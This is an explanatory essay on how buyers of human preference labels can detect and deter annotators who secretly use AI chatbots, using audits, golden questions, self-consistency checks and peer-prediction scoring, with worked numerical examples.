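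audit rate × (detection rate − false positive rate) × penalty > saving from AI use

Polinsky and Shavell (2008) give the same condition for fines in *law, public enforcement of*, a survey of the economics of law enforcement. Failing to fine a guilty person lowers the expected fine for cheating, and fining an innocent one makes honesty less worthwhile, so both mistakes weaken deterrence.

Suppose the earlier detector, with its 80% detection rate and 5% false positive rate, is used for audits, and a flagged annotator loses $100 in future work, the profit on 50 careful batches. Auditing 12% of batches is then just enough to deter AI use. Using AI raises the chance of being flagged in an audit by 75 percentage points, so the added expected loss is 12% × 75% × $100, or $9 a batch, which equals the saving. A careful annotator loses an average of $0.60 a batch to false flags. If the penalty is only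 $10, even auditing every batch fails, because the added expected loss is $7.50, less than the $9 saving. Audits also won't deter someone on the last batch of a project, who has no future work there to lose, unless the vendor can withhold pay or ban them from other projects.

The condition suggests a cheap strategy, which Polinsky and Shavell trace to the economist Gary Becker: check rarely and punish heavily. Doubling the penalty to $200 halves the necessary audit rate to 6%. But a vendor can't take much more from an annotator than their pay and future work. Heavier penalties also do nothing to reduce the average cost of false flags to careful annotators. At the lowest audit rate that deters AI use, that cost is:

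saving from AI use × false positive rate/(detection rate − false positive rate)

The penalty has dropped out, so only a better check helps.

| Check | Detection rate | False positive rate | Audit rate needed with a $100 penalty | Careful annotator's average loss per batch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier detector | 80% | 5% | 12% | $0.60 |
| More cautious detector | 60% | 1% | 15% | $0.15 |
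| University lecturers | 57% | 36% | 43% | $15.43 |

The more cautious detector misses twice as many AI users but costs careful annotators a quarter as much. Reviewers as error-prone as the lecturers would be useless at any audit rate, because a careful annotator makes only $2 on a $12 batch. Polinsky and Shavell note that mistaken punishment discourages people from taking part. In this market, careful annotators would leave, which the audits were meant to prevent.

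Penalties should also depend on how serious the offence is. If a vendor dismisses people for any AI use, an annotator who has already used a chatbot to tidy a sentence risks little more by using it to choose the answer.

A buyer who can't penalise individual annotators can charge the vendor instead. An AI-made batch is worth $12 less than a careful one. Suppose the buyer audits 5% of batches with the same detector, which catches 75% of AI-made batches, and charges the vendor $320 for each flagged batch. The vendor would then pay an average of $12 per AI-made batch (5% × 75% × $320), which covers the buyer's loss. False flags would cost the vendor an average of $0.80 per careful batch. These charges would give the vendor a financial reason to police its annotators, even though the buyer doesn't audit most of their work.

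### Not everyone calculates

The deterrence condition describes someone who cheats whenever they expect to gain from it. In *Monitoring, Motivation and Management*, Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002) tested how many people behave this way by varying the rate of monitoring for telemarketing staff doing their normal jobs. A significant fraction cheated roughly as the theory predicts, but a substantial proportion did not respond to changes in monitoring.

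MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators* surveyed the staff with statements such as "The company cares about me" and received 156 responses. People with below-average attitudes toward the company logged 79% more "bad calls", the measure of cheating. This is only a correlation, and people who cheat may talk themselves into disliking their employer.

A buyer may need less auditing than the condition implies, because some annotators will be careful anyway. But if resentment leads to cheating, audits that annotators consider unfair could make some of them less careful. A vendor that cuts pay, as Mercor did, might have to audit more afterwards.

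### Checking labels against an expert

The obvious way to audit a preference label is to have an expert make the same comparison and see whether the two agree. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, calculated how much such an audit reveals. In their model, an annotator reads a share e of the comparisons carefully and flips a coin for the rest. The chance of agreeing with the expert is:

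(1 + c × e)/2, where c = 4 × (p − ½) × (q − ½)

Here p is the probability that a careful annotator prefers answer A, and q is the probability that the expert does. If both are 70%, c is only 0.16. A fully careful annotator then agrees with the expert 58% of the time, and a coin-flipper agrees 50% of the time, as in the earlier example.

Real data sets contain easier comparisons too, so the researchers estimated the minimum number of labels that any test would need on four public data sets. On three of them, a test needed between 100 and 500 labels per annotator to reach reasonable error rates. The fourth had clearer comparisons and needed far fewer. These figures are optimistic because they assume the tester knows exactly how people in general would divide on every comparison.

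If an annotator makes 1,000 labels a week and the buyer checks them weekly, an expert would have to redo a few hundred each week. A buyer who can afford that could instead pay experts to make the labels, but would still have to find out whether the experts were careful.

Expert checks are more practical when the work has more to inspect. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) describes a system for students who grade each other's essays. Teaching assistants also grade a random sample of the essays, and the students who graded those essays earn a reward for matching the assistants' grades. Everyone else gets a fixed reward. Careful grading is then the best strategy whatever other students do, because nobody's reward depends on a classmate's grades. A three-year study of a large class found that the system worked well.

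The researchers also proved that, under certain conditions, this needs fewer trusted grades than a system that also scores people against one another. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) objects that the proof effectively assumes its conclusion, but accepts the underlying worry that people can coordinate on something easy to see, such as an essay's length.

### Asking the same question twice

*How Humans Help LLMs* proposes a cheaper check that needs no expert. The buyer shows an annotator some comparisons twice and counts how often the two choices match. Two annotators with different tastes in poetry can each choose consistently, so differences in taste no longer obscure the result.

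Suppose careful annotators repeat their own choice 95% of the time and coin-flippers 50% of the time. If the buyer repeats five comparisons and requires at least four matches, 98% of careful annotators pass and 81% of coin-flippers fail. The expert audit described at the start needed about 240 comparisons to do roughly as well. Catching someone who is careful 80% of the time would take more repeats, about 50, because that person matches on 86% of comparisons.

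The paper measures the advantage with Fisher information, which is how much one checked label reveals about an annotator's effort:

information = c²/(1 − c²e²)

In this example, c is 0.9 for repeated questions instead of 0.16. If the buyer wants annotators to be careful 90% of the time, the information is 2.36 for a repeated comparison and 0.026 for an expert check of a 70/30 comparison, so one repeat is as informative as about 90 expert checks.

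That advantage depends on careful annotators being consistent, which the researchers assume. Wu's experiment with secretly swapped choices gives some reason to doubt this. If careful annotators agreed with their own earlier answers only 75% of the time, c would fall to 0.5.

The method also assumes that careless annotators choose at random. Someone who always clicks the answer on the left would be perfectly consistent, although the buyer can catch them by swapping the answers' positions the second time. Annotators who copy a chatbot's choices are harder to catch. A chatbot shown the same two answers twice will usually pick the same one, so someone who copies it may well look more consistent than a careful person. Swapping positions would help only if the chatbot's choice depends on which answer comes first.

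### A bonus for passing

Golden questions are ones whose answers the buyer already knows, so the buyer can check annotators without redoing ordinary work. Liu and colleagues, whose model of unseen effort appeared earlier, analyse a contract in which every annotator gets base pay. The buyer estimates each annotator's effort from their answers to a set of golden questions, and adds a bonus if the estimate is high enough.

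More questions should make such a test more reliable. Suppose the pass mark is 80%. An annotator who gets 90% of golden questions right has a 7% chance of failing a 10-question test but less than a 0.1% chance of failing a 100-question test. If annotators' effort stayed the same, the risk of wrongly failing a good annotator would shrink exponentially as the buyer added questions.

But once the annotator in the example realises that 90% accuracy is more than they need to pass, they can let it slip to 86% and still pass the longer test 96% of the time. As the test gets more accurate, annotators can work closer to the pass mark. A buyer who wants 90% accuracy therefore has to raise the pass mark towards 90%, which brings back some of the risk of failing annotators who deserve to pass.

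Liu and colleagues prove that, because of this, the risk shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of golden questions. Going from 10 questions to 100 cuts the risk by a factor of about 4.5, and going from 100 to 1,000 cuts it by a further factor of about 3.9. The risk costs the buyer money because most people want extra pay for accepting an uncertain bonus. If annotators didn't mind uncertainty, one golden question would be enough in theory.

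The buyer can also pay a little for each golden question the annotator gets right. The buyer's loss then shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and *How Humans Help LLMs* proves that no other kind of contract can reduce it faster. Liu and colleagues still see an advantage in the single bonus, because a pass mark gives the buyer a clearer idea of how much effort to expect. These rates leave out constants that depend on the job, so they show how quickly extra questions help but not how many a particular buyer needs.

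### Choosing the questions

Liu and colleagues argue that a golden question needs a clear answer and must look like the rest of the work. If careful people would split evenly on the question, a wrong answer is not evidence of low effort. If the question is easy to spot, annotators can concentrate on it and ignore everything else.

To find such questions cheaply, the researchers use a reward model. For each unlabelled comparison, it predicts the probability that people prefer one answer to the other, and the buyer keeps the comparisons with predictions furthest from 50%. Human experts can then remove any unsuitable ones. On most of the six data sets tested, the reward model's predictions matched the recorded labels more than 90% of the time among the tenth of comparisons with the most confident predictions. In one of the six, however, the recorded labels came from GPT-4, so the match there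 is only between two models.

The researchers tested these questions on 90 people on Prolific. Each person read nine pairs of chatbot answers and chose the safer answer in each. Two of the nine pairs were golden questions, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base pay. For 45 people, the golden questions looked like the rest. The other 45 saw the same two questions with an added instruction to select a particular answer, as in an ordinary attention check.

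| Type of golden question | Accuracy on the other seven, people who passed | Accuracy on the other seven, people who failed | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Looks like the others | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Contains an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Golden questions that looked like ordinary questions were better at identifying weak annotators, but with only 45 people in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance. The experiment also doesn't show that golden questions make people work harder, because everyone was given them and could earn the bonus.

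### Questions that a chatbot gets wrong

Questions chosen this way are poorly suited to catching people who use AI, because a reward model picks the comparisons on which models are most confident and experts keep those the models get right. For the two golden questions in the Prolific experiment, a reward model put the probability of the right answer above 99.99%. Some of the prompts asked for help with smuggling weapons or bullying a classmate, and a chatbot could easily tell which reply was safer. Someone who clicked at random had a 25% chance of passing, but someone who copied a chatbot's answers would almost certainly have passed and received the bonus.

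To catch people who copy an AI model, the buyer needs comparisons on which careful people reliably choose one answer and AI models choose the other. Liu and colleagues didn't test such questions. Suppose a buyer has ten of them, and careful annotators choose the verified human answer 80% of the time, while people who copy a model choose it 20% of the time. If passing requires at least six verified answers, 97% of careful annotators would pass, as would under 1% of copiers.

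These questions are worse than ordinary ones at catching random clickers, 38% of whom would get at least six right. A buyer can use both kinds. The table adds ten ordinary golden questions with a pass mark of eight. Careful annotators get each ordinary question right 95% of the time, and copiers 99%.

| Annotator | Passes ordinary questions | Passes questions that models get wrong | Passes both |
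| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful | 99% | 97% | 96% |
| Clicks at random | 5% | 38% | 2% |
| Copies a model | Nearly 100% | 0.6% | 0.6% |

Suitable questions are hard to find. A buyer could start with old comparisons on which the recorded human label differs from the models' choice, but many of those labels will be mistakes. Each candidate therefore needs new labels from people working under supervision without a chatbot. If ten people spend ten minutes each on a candidate at $50 an hour, checking it costs $83. If the new labels confirm the recorded one for one candidate in five, each usable question costs about $420 and a set of ten costs $4,200. That is affordable for a $500,000 contract, provided that the questions stay usable long enough.

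Golden questions that separate people from models may not stay useful for long, because models change. If a new chatbot chooses the human answer on half of the questions, 38% of the people who copy it will pass. The buyer should run current models on the questions before each use and discard any that the models now answer as people do. Annotators may also use a model that the buyer hasn't tried, but this is less of a problem because models tend to share errors.

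A more serious problem is that the test can fail careful people whose tastes are closer to a chatbot's. An annotator who honestly prefers the models' choice on 60% of these questions has only a 17% chance of passing. If the buyer dismisses everyone who fails, the remaining annotators and their labels will disagree with AI models more than people in general do. The buyer can limit this bias by choosing questions on which nearly everybody agrees, or by treating a failure as a reason to investigate rather than as proof.

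### Reuse and leaks

A golden question works only while annotators don't recognise it. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) warns against using a few golden questions in a large batch, because workers can work together to identify them and then answer only those carefully. An annotator with a list of the golden questions can answer those by hand and use a chatbot for the rest.

Repetition is one way workers can identify golden questions. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) notes that workers flag these questions when a small pool forces the buyer to repeat them. To reduce this risk, *Assessing the quality of sources in Wikidata across languages* (2021) estimated how many tasks one worker was likely to do and calculated the chance that the worker would never see a repeat with pools of different sizes. The researchers then set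 aside 45 of the 385 items in each language as golden questions, and later added their own answers for those items to the final data.

A pool of 45 golden questions would not last long in a large annotation project. If the buyer draws from it at random, an annotator has a 21% chance of seeing a repeat among the first five golden questions and a 48% chance among the first eight. Repeating some ordinary comparisons too, as the self-consistency check does, would make a repeat a weaker sign of a golden question.

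Annotators who talk to each other can find golden questions even faster. If each ordinary comparison goes to only one person, any comparison that two people have seen is suspicious. Two annotators who have each seen ten different golden questions from a pool of 45 will have about two in common. With a pool of 1,000, they would have about a 10% chance of sharing any. Liu and colleagues suggest using a few tens of golden questions, up to a hundred, partly because a smaller set is easier for annotators to attack. But in a project with 10,000 contractors who each see one golden question a day, about 100 people would see each question in a pool of 100 every day.

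Leaks weaken deterrence. If half of the AI users have the leaked list, the detection rate falls from 80% to 40%, and the buyer in the first example has to audit 26% of batches instead of 12%.

Buyers can replace leaked questions with new ones generated by a program, which could, for example, insert an obvious factual error into one of two good answers. These questions work well against careless clicking, but a chatbot would also notice most such errors, so they would rarely catch workers who rely on one. Buyers most need to protect the questions that models get wrong, because these are expensive to replace. It might be sensible to reserve them for occasional checks on workers already under suspicion.

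The buyer can instead have experts check a random sample of finished answers. Annotators can't leak which answers the buyer will check, because the buyer chooses them afterwards. But for preference labels, this again requires hundreds of expert comparisons per annotator.

### Reviewers who use AI

Audits depend on reviewers, who have the same temptation to use AI as annotators. The instructions that Cox obtained forbid reviewers on OpenAI projects to use any AI, including the writing assistant Grammarly and AI translation, even to write comments. All three contractors on those projects confirmed the rule. Reviewers may still break it. Bob had used AI himself before Outlier promoted him to catch others doing so.

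A reviewer who relies on a chatbot can reverse the effect of an audit. Suppose the reviewer checks 20 comparisons by asking a chatbot for the better answer, and flags anyone who agrees with it on fewer than 16. If careful annotators agree with the chatbot 70% of the time and annotators who copy their answers from an AI agree 95% of the time, the reviewer flags 76% of the careful annotators and 0.3% of the copiers. The detection rate is lower than the false positive rate, so more auditing makes AI use more attractive.

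If a fifth of reviewers behave this way and the rest are as accurate as the earlier detector, the buyer has to audit 20% of batches to deter annotators from using AI. False flags then cost a careful annotator an average of $3.87 a batch, more than the $2 profit. The profit disappears once about one reviewer in nine uses AI.

A vendor can test reviewers with far fewer checks than it needs for annotators. It can plant work that careful people produced under supervision and count how often a reviewer flags it. Out of 20 such files, an honest reviewer with a 5% false positive rate would flag about one, and a reviewer who relied on the chatbot would flag about 15. The planted files would also let the buyer estimate the false positive rate, which it needs to tell whether the deterrence condition holds.

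### Wrongful dismissal and appeals

The risk of a false flag adds up over a long project. Suppose the buyer audits 12% of batches and 5% of honest work fails the audit. A careful annotator then has a 0.6% chance of a false flag on each batch, but a 26% chance of at least one over 50 batches. One contractor told Cox that AI use is "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP". If a single flag led to dismissal, about a quarter of careful annotators would lose their jobs within 50 batches.

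Requiring two flags would cut that to about 4%, if the errors were independent, and would still catch 96% of people who used AI for every batch. But catching them would take about twice as long, and the first flag would carry no penalty. A vendor could make up for this by auditing flagged annotators more often. Polinsky and Shavell point out that when people dislike risk, the possibility of mistakes is generally a reason for lighter penalties.

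Fear of a false accusation can also change how honest people work. Reviewers treat fast work and dashes as warning signs, so a quick annotator who likes dashes has a reason to slow down and stop using them. That wastes the annotator's time without improving the labels.

An appeal would help, but it is hard to rebut an accusation that OpenAI's reviewers may not explain. The self-consistency method suggests an appeal that works even if the vendor reveals nothing about its evidence. The vendor could ask the annotator to redo 20 comparisons from their own earlier work, under supervision and without a chatbot. This would show whether their unaided choices match the labels they sold, while an ordinary supervised test would show only that they can do the work. Suppose honest annotators repeat 95% of their earlier choices, while people who copied a chatbot match its choices only 70% of the time when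 they decide for themselves. If an appeal requires at least 17 matches, 98% of honest annotators and 11% of copiers would succeed.

In the earlier group of 1,000 annotators, the detector flagged 40 AI users and about 48 honest people. This appeal would clear about 47 of the honest people and four of the AI users. Paying all 88 for their time, at four minutes a comparison and $50 an hour, would cost about $5,900 plus supervision. The detection rate after appeals would drop from 80% to about 71%, but the false positive rate would fall to less than 0.1%. The buyer would need to audit 13% of batches instead of 12%, and false flags would cost careful annotators about a cent a batch instead of 60 cents.

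The fairness of the appeal depends on how consistently honest annotators repeat their own choices. If they repeated 85% of them, 35% of these annotators would lose their appeals. A vendor could measure that consistency by having annotators who are not under suspicion redo some of their own work, then set the pass mark accordingly.

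## Scoring annotators against one another

Audits and golden questions compare an annotator's work with an answer the buyer trusts, but trusted answers to preference comparisons are expensive. Peer prediction doesn't need trusted answers because it scores annotators on how their answers relate to other annotators' answers. Simple versions can reward people for copying an AI model. A version from 2025 avoids much of this problem by discounting the answers the model would have produced.

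### Plain agreement

The simplest method gives the same comparison to two annotators and awards each a point if they choose the same answer.

Suppose some annotators copy an AI model that chooses A on half of the comparisons and B on the other half. When the model chooses A, two honest annotators both choose A 50% of the time, both choose B 20% of the time, and disagree the remaining 30%. When it chooses B, the 50% and 20% are swapped. Honest pairs therefore agree 70% of the time. Each copier independently gives the model's answer 95% of the time and the other answer 5% of the time, so two copiers agree 90.5% of the time.

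A copier whose colleagues are all honest agrees with them 63.5% of the time and would stand out as a poor worker. But if about a fifth of the colleagues also copy, copying scores as well as honest work, and if more of them copy, it scores better.

Scoring annotators simply by how often they agree can also reward people who give the same answer every time. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a data set in which 5% of messages are toxic. If careful annotators are right 90% of the time, they agree with one another on 82% of messages, while someone who answers "not toxic" every time without reading agrees with them on 86%.

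### Subtracting agreement that means nothing

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, proposed a correction for yes-or-no questions. An annotator still earns a point for matching a colleague on the same question, but the buyer subtracts a point if the annotator's answer to one question matches the colleague's answer to a different question. Answers to unrelated questions can match only because both people tend to give that answer.

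In the toxicity example, careful annotators match on 82% of shared messages and about 76% of unrelated ones, so their average score is 0.06. The person who always answers "not toxic" matches on 86% of both, so they score zero. Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that if everyone puts in effort and answers honestly, nobody gains by deviating, and no other stable pattern of behaviour pays better. Their proof assumes that each question has a right answer and that people who make no effort can only guess.

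Many preference labels start out on a scale with more than two points, which can also give graders a reason to merge neighbouring grades. If one grader gives an essay 1 out of 5, a colleague is more likely than usual to give it a 1 or a 2. When only exact matches count, both graders can gain by reporting 1 whenever they think the essay deserves either grade. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, looked for this pattern in 325,523 grades that students in online courses gave each other on 104 questions. Exact matching was safe from such merging on only about a third of the questions with three possible grades, and on none of the questions with more than three.

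Their solution, the correlated agreement mechanism, counts two answers as matching if they occur together on the same question more often than chance would predict. For answers a and b, it calculates:

Δ(a, b) = P(one annotator says a and the other says b) − P(a) × P(b)

Two ratings count as a match when their Δ is positive, so a 1 and a 2 can count as agreement. Shnayder and colleagues proved that no combination of strategies earns a higher expected score than honest reporting, and that anyone who answers without looking scores zero on average. The annotators must not know which questions the buyer will use for the subtraction.

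However, a copied answer depends on the question, because the model was given the question. In the running example, the answers divide evenly between A and B, so any two people match on 50% of unrelated comparisons. Subtracting that from each pair's match rate leaves 0.20 for honest pairs and 0.405 for pairs of copiers. Shnayder and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that people may do better by coordinating on a source of information the buyer didn't intend to collect.

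### Discounting what the AI would say

Zhang and colleagues adapt correlated agreement by comparing only questions on which the buyer's own AI model gave the same answer. With two possible answers, their method works as follows:

1. The buyer has an AI model answer the comparisons and sorts them into those where it chose A and those where it chose B.
2. For each comparison an annotator has done, the buyer picks a random colleague who also did it and adds a point if their choices match.
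3. The buyer picks another of that colleague's comparisons from the same AI group and subtracts a point if the annotator's original choice matches the colleague's choice there.
4. The buyer averages the results within each group, then combines the groups according to how often the AI gave each answer.

When the AI chose A, honest annotators choose A 65% of the time. Two honest annotators' answers match 70% of the time on the same comparison and 54.5% of the time on different ones (0.65 × 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.35), so their score is the difference, 0.155. Two copiers' answers match 90.5% of the time in both cases, so they score zero.

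| Pair | Plain agreement | Correlated agreement | Zhang and colleagues' score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two honest annotators | 70% | 0.20 | 0.155 |
| One honest annotator, one copier | 63.5% | 0.135 | 0 |
| Two copiers | 90.5% | 0.405 | 0 |

Honest annotators earn their score by disagreeing with the AI on the same comparisons. When the AI chose A, two honest annotators both choose B 20% of the time, compared with about 12% expected by chance. The score therefore measures the information that humans add to the AI's choices.

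The extra AI labels cost almost nothing, but the method needs more than one person to do the same comparison. In this example, a buyer needs about 55 shared comparisons per annotator to catch four in five copiers while wrongly flagging one in twenty honest annotators, assuming most colleagues are honest. That figure relies on a refinement from Shnayder and colleagues, which reduces noise by averaging over many unrelated questions in step 3. With one random question each time, the buyer needs about 110.

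Each shared comparison tests two annotators, so giving each annotator 55 of them requires about 28 extra labels per annotator, which cost $28 to $280 at $1 to $10 a label. The expert check described at the start needed about 240 labels per annotator to achieve the same error rates in catching coin-flippers.

### How well it finds cheats

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 10,461 preference questions. Two ordinary annotators and two experts had answered each question on a five-point scale. Real data sets don't record who cheated, so the researchers treated the existing labels as honest and replaced some annotators with simulated cheats. These cheats copied GPT-4, answered at random, or gave the most common answer nine times out of ten, and each type made up at most 20% of annotators.

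They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen honest annotator scores higher than a randomly chosen cheat. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The new method reached 0.85, compared with 0.70 for the best older methods. It was also more reliable across different mixtures of cheats. In the worst tenth of trials, its AUC was 0.77 or lower, while the older methods fell to 0.45 or lower, meaning they ranked cheats above honest annotators more often than not.

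The advantage depended on which AI model the cheats copied. The next table includes Dawid–Skene, a standard method from 1979 that estimates the right answers and each annotator's error rates together.

| Model copied | Plain agreement | Correlated agreement | Dawid–Skene | Zhang and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
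| Mistral-7B | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Gemma-2-2b | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

Dawid–Skene matched or beat the new method for every model except GPT-4. The other four models were weaker, and their choices probably differed enough from people's that annotators who copied them looked like bad annotators. GPT-4's labels were harder to tell from people's. Before any correction, they had more in common with human labels than two experts' labels had with each other. Annotators can now use much stronger models than any in the table, so the GPT-4 row is probably the best guide to what a buyer faces today.

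On a second data set of 3,459 social media comments labelled for hatefulness, offensiveness and toxicity, the new method beat the best older method by only 0.01 to 0.02 when annotators cheated with GPT-4.

The buyer needs AI labels for only some of the questions. Labelling half was enough to beat ordinary correlated agreement in all but one of the cases tested, and labelling a fifth was sometimes enough.

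### Which assumptions held

Zhang and colleagues proved two guarantees. The stronger one covers every kind of cheating but depends on two conditions. Once the buyer knows its own model's answer, a copier's answer must add almost no information about the right answer or about what another copier will say. The researchers found that neither condition held, even when everyone used the same model.

A model whose answers are more consistent on some comparisons than on others could produce this result. Suppose that among comparisons where the buyer's model chose A, it would choose A again every time on 80% and half the time on the other 20%. Two copiers who each run the model afresh would then agree 90% of the time on the same comparison and 82% of the time on different ones. Their score is the difference, 0.08, which is about half what honest annotators score, instead of zero.

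The weaker guarantee covers annotators who copy or guess on a random share of questions and answer the rest honestly. It requires the answers of two honest annotators to share more information, after accounting for the buyer's AI labels, than those of two copiers or of a copier and an honest annotator. This generally held when the buyer and the copiers used the same model. The exception was the preference data with GPT-4, where the researchers' measure of shared information was 0.256 for two copiers and 0.225 for two people.

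The method therefore worked best in the one case where its guarantee did not hold. It worked because at most a fifth of annotators copied GPT-4, so copiers were scored mostly against people who had not. If nearly everyone on a project copied GPT-4, they could score higher than annotators on a project where everyone worked honestly.

Partial copying is harder to catch. An annotator who copies at random 30% of the time would score about 0.11 in the running example, and the buyer would need about 590 shared comparisons to detect the copying as reliably as it detected full copying with 55. The weaker guarantee doesn't cover someone who asks a chatbot only about the hard comparisons, because that copying isn't random.

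### Guessing which model the cheats use

The buyer also has to condition on the model that the annotators are copying. Suppose they copy a different model exactly, and it chooses A on 80% of the comparisons where the buyer's model chose A. Among those comparisons, two copiers always agree when they label the same one and agree 68% of the time when they label different ones. The difference gives them a score of 0.32, twice an honest pair's score.

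Zhang and colleagues suggest scoring each annotator once for every model that annotators might be using, and keeping the lowest score. Honest annotators should do reasonably well whichever model the buyer discounts, while copiers should do badly on at least one. This method worked best overall in a test where the cheats chose between two models and the buyer had labels from both. The researchers add that if every cheat used a different model, older methods would catch them as outliers, but this is less reassuring given the evidence that models make many of the same mistakes.

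All five models in these tests date from 2024 or earlier, and there seems to be no published test of the method against annotators who copy newer ones. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to larger models, including one with 405 billion parameters, but it scores the models' own answers rather than human labels. Larger models received higher scores across 85 subject areas, even when a small model was the judge. This result is encouraging for evaluating AI, but it suggests that peer prediction might reward annotators for copying a better model if scores aren't corrected for AI use.

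Better models would also leave less information in human choices that the model can't already predict. Suppose a new model predicts people so well that, when it predicts A, honest pairs both choose A 83% of the time, both choose B 3% of the time and disagree 14% of the time. The honest score falls from 0.155 to 0.04, and the buyer needs about 340 shared comparisons per annotator instead of 55.

Zhang and colleagues warn that the method can mislead if AI models become much better than people at a task, because it would then reward mistakes that people share. For example, two annotators would earn points for both preferring a well-written but faulty proof, even though the AI chose correctly.

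### Would spot checks be better?

Gao and colleagues give the example of students who could agree on essay grades by looking only at length. They proved that, without prior knowledge of how honest answers are distributed, no method relying only on people's reports can guarantee that honesty earns the highest reward. Such a method can't distinguish the information the buyer wants from another pattern that people happen to agree on.

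Annotators comparing two chatbot answers could all choose the longer one. They would always agree, and if the longer answer were labeled A half the time, their correlated agreement score would be 0.50, compared with 0.20 for honest annotators.

Gao and colleagues found that, under certain conditions, none of the general-purpose peer prediction methods they examined reduces the number of spot checks a buyer needs, because peer prediction penalizes the only honest person in a lazy group.

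Suppose careful work costs an annotator 10 cents more per comparison than choosing the longer answer, and earns 50 cents more when an expert checks it. If the buyer pays a flat rate for unchecked work, checking 20% of comparisons is just enough to make careful work worthwhile. Now suppose the buyer instead pays annotators for agreeing with one another on unchecked work, and an annotator who works carefully while everyone else chooses the longer answer loses 5 cents on each unchecked comparison. The buyer then has to check about 27% of comparisons to make careful work worthwhile.

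Experiments on whether people coordinate this way have had mixed results. Gao and colleagues cite some in which participants answered truthfully and one in which they colluded on uninformative answers.

*Spot Check Equivalence* challenges three assumptions behind the finding on spot checks. Gao and colleagues add up rewards question by question, but a tournament that pays people by rank can motivate them for less money. They also fix the size of the reward for a checked answer, although a larger reward would allow fewer checks, as in the deterrence condition. Finally, they assume that people who make no effort all receive exactly the same easily obtained information.

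*Spot Check Equivalence* compares the two approaches by estimating what share of tasks an ideal spot check would have to cover to motivate workers as well as scoring them against one another does. In a simulation with 50 workers and 500 tasks, plain agreement did better than checking 60% of tasks when workers made a fairly high effort. Correlated agreement did slightly worse than checking 50%. Both did poorly when everyone made little effort, because each worker's score then depended on colleagues' noisy answers. The simulated workers answered at random when they made no effort, so we can learn little from these figures about workers who all get their answers from the same chatbot.

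Other researchers have tried to make peer prediction resistant to information that takes little effort to get. *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (2018) proposes paying careful people for correctly predicting what careless people will say. This assumes that anyone who works carefully also knows what careless people would have noticed.

Zhang and colleagues don't need that assumption, because the buyer can get the low-effort information directly by running an AI model. Their method also falls outside Gao and colleagues' proof, which covers only methods that rely entirely on people's reports. But the method discounts only one shortcut at a time. If the AI chooses the longer answer 70% of the time, annotators who always choose the longer answer still score 0.42. The buyer could discount length in the same way, but only after identifying it as a shortcut.

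The choice between the two approaches depends largely on the cost of a trusted answer. Dasgupta and Ghosh dismiss random checking as too wasteful at the scale required. That objection is reasonable for preference labels but much weaker for essays or code.

Buyers can also combine peer prediction with spot checks. Gao and colleagues suggest that the chance of a spot check could depend on what annotators report. A buyer could pay a flat rate, use peer prediction to decide whom to investigate, and ask those annotators to redo some of their comparisons under supervision.

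### Honest annotators with minority views

A low score can also mean that an annotator honestly disagrees with most colleagues. Suppose one annotator in ten belongs to a group with its own tastes. Its members agree with one another as much as other honest annotators do, but after accounting for the AI's answer, their choices are unrelated to everyone else's. They score 0.155 with one another and zero with the rest, for an average of about 0.016. A buyer would struggle to distinguish them from copiers. If their tastes were opposite to the majority's, they would score below zero.

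*Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019) criticises majority voting for discouraging honest feedback and overlooking good information from the minority. Peer prediction is supposed to make honesty the best strategy even for annotators in the minority, provided that others are honest. But many of these methods, including Zhang and colleagues', assume that annotators are interchangeable, so that each person's own opinion is a good guide to other people's. Annotators who know that their taste is unusual could score higher by guessing what the majority likes.

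Evidence suggests that similar filters remove the wrong people. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) tested three ways of finding spammers from annotators' labels on subjective tasks, including measures of agreement. Most spammers' labels looked much like those of good annotators, and spammers often labeled less randomly than honest people. Trying to remove spammers could instead remove annotators with minority opinions, which distorts the data even if every remaining label is honest.

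In Zhang and colleagues' simulation, some real annotators scored below the average cheat. The researchers suggest that these people may already have been cheating or may have had particularly hard questions. Some may also have had unusual tastes, and the scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

An honest annotator whose taste closely matches the AI's will score badly under this method, as they would on golden questions that models get wrong. Here, though, the low score accurately reflects how little their labels add.

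One remedy is to score people against others from the same group. In the example, this would raise the minority's average from 0.016 to 0.155, while copiers would still score zero whichever group they claimed. But if the buyer assigned comparisons at random, only one in ten of a minority annotator's shared comparisons would be with another member of the minority, so each would need about 550 to get 55 useful ones. The buyer could reduce that number by deliberately giving members the same work.

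*NUTMEG* (2025) takes a related approach, using a statistical model that allows the right answer to differ between groups. In simulations, it recovered both groups' answers even though the minority had only a quarter as much data. Its estimates of each annotator's reliability correlated at 0.81 with the true values, with no significant difference between the groups. It is less dependable when very few minority annotators see the same item, because their disagreement then looks like spam.

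A buyer can avoid accusing anyone by scoring a whole delivery. If a share a of annotators copy the AI and the buyer pairs people at random, only pairs of honest annotators contribute to the average:

average score = (1 − a)² × honest score

Suppose a supervised group without access to chatbots scores 0.155 and a vendor's delivery scores 0.076. The formula gives a copying share of 30%, and with 5,000 shared comparisons the sampling error is about six percentage points either way. People who click at random also score zero, so the estimate covers everyone who adds no human information. The supervised group must have the same mix of tastes as the vendor's annotators, because a more varied workforce would score lower even if nobody copied.

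## Changing what is bought and how people are paid

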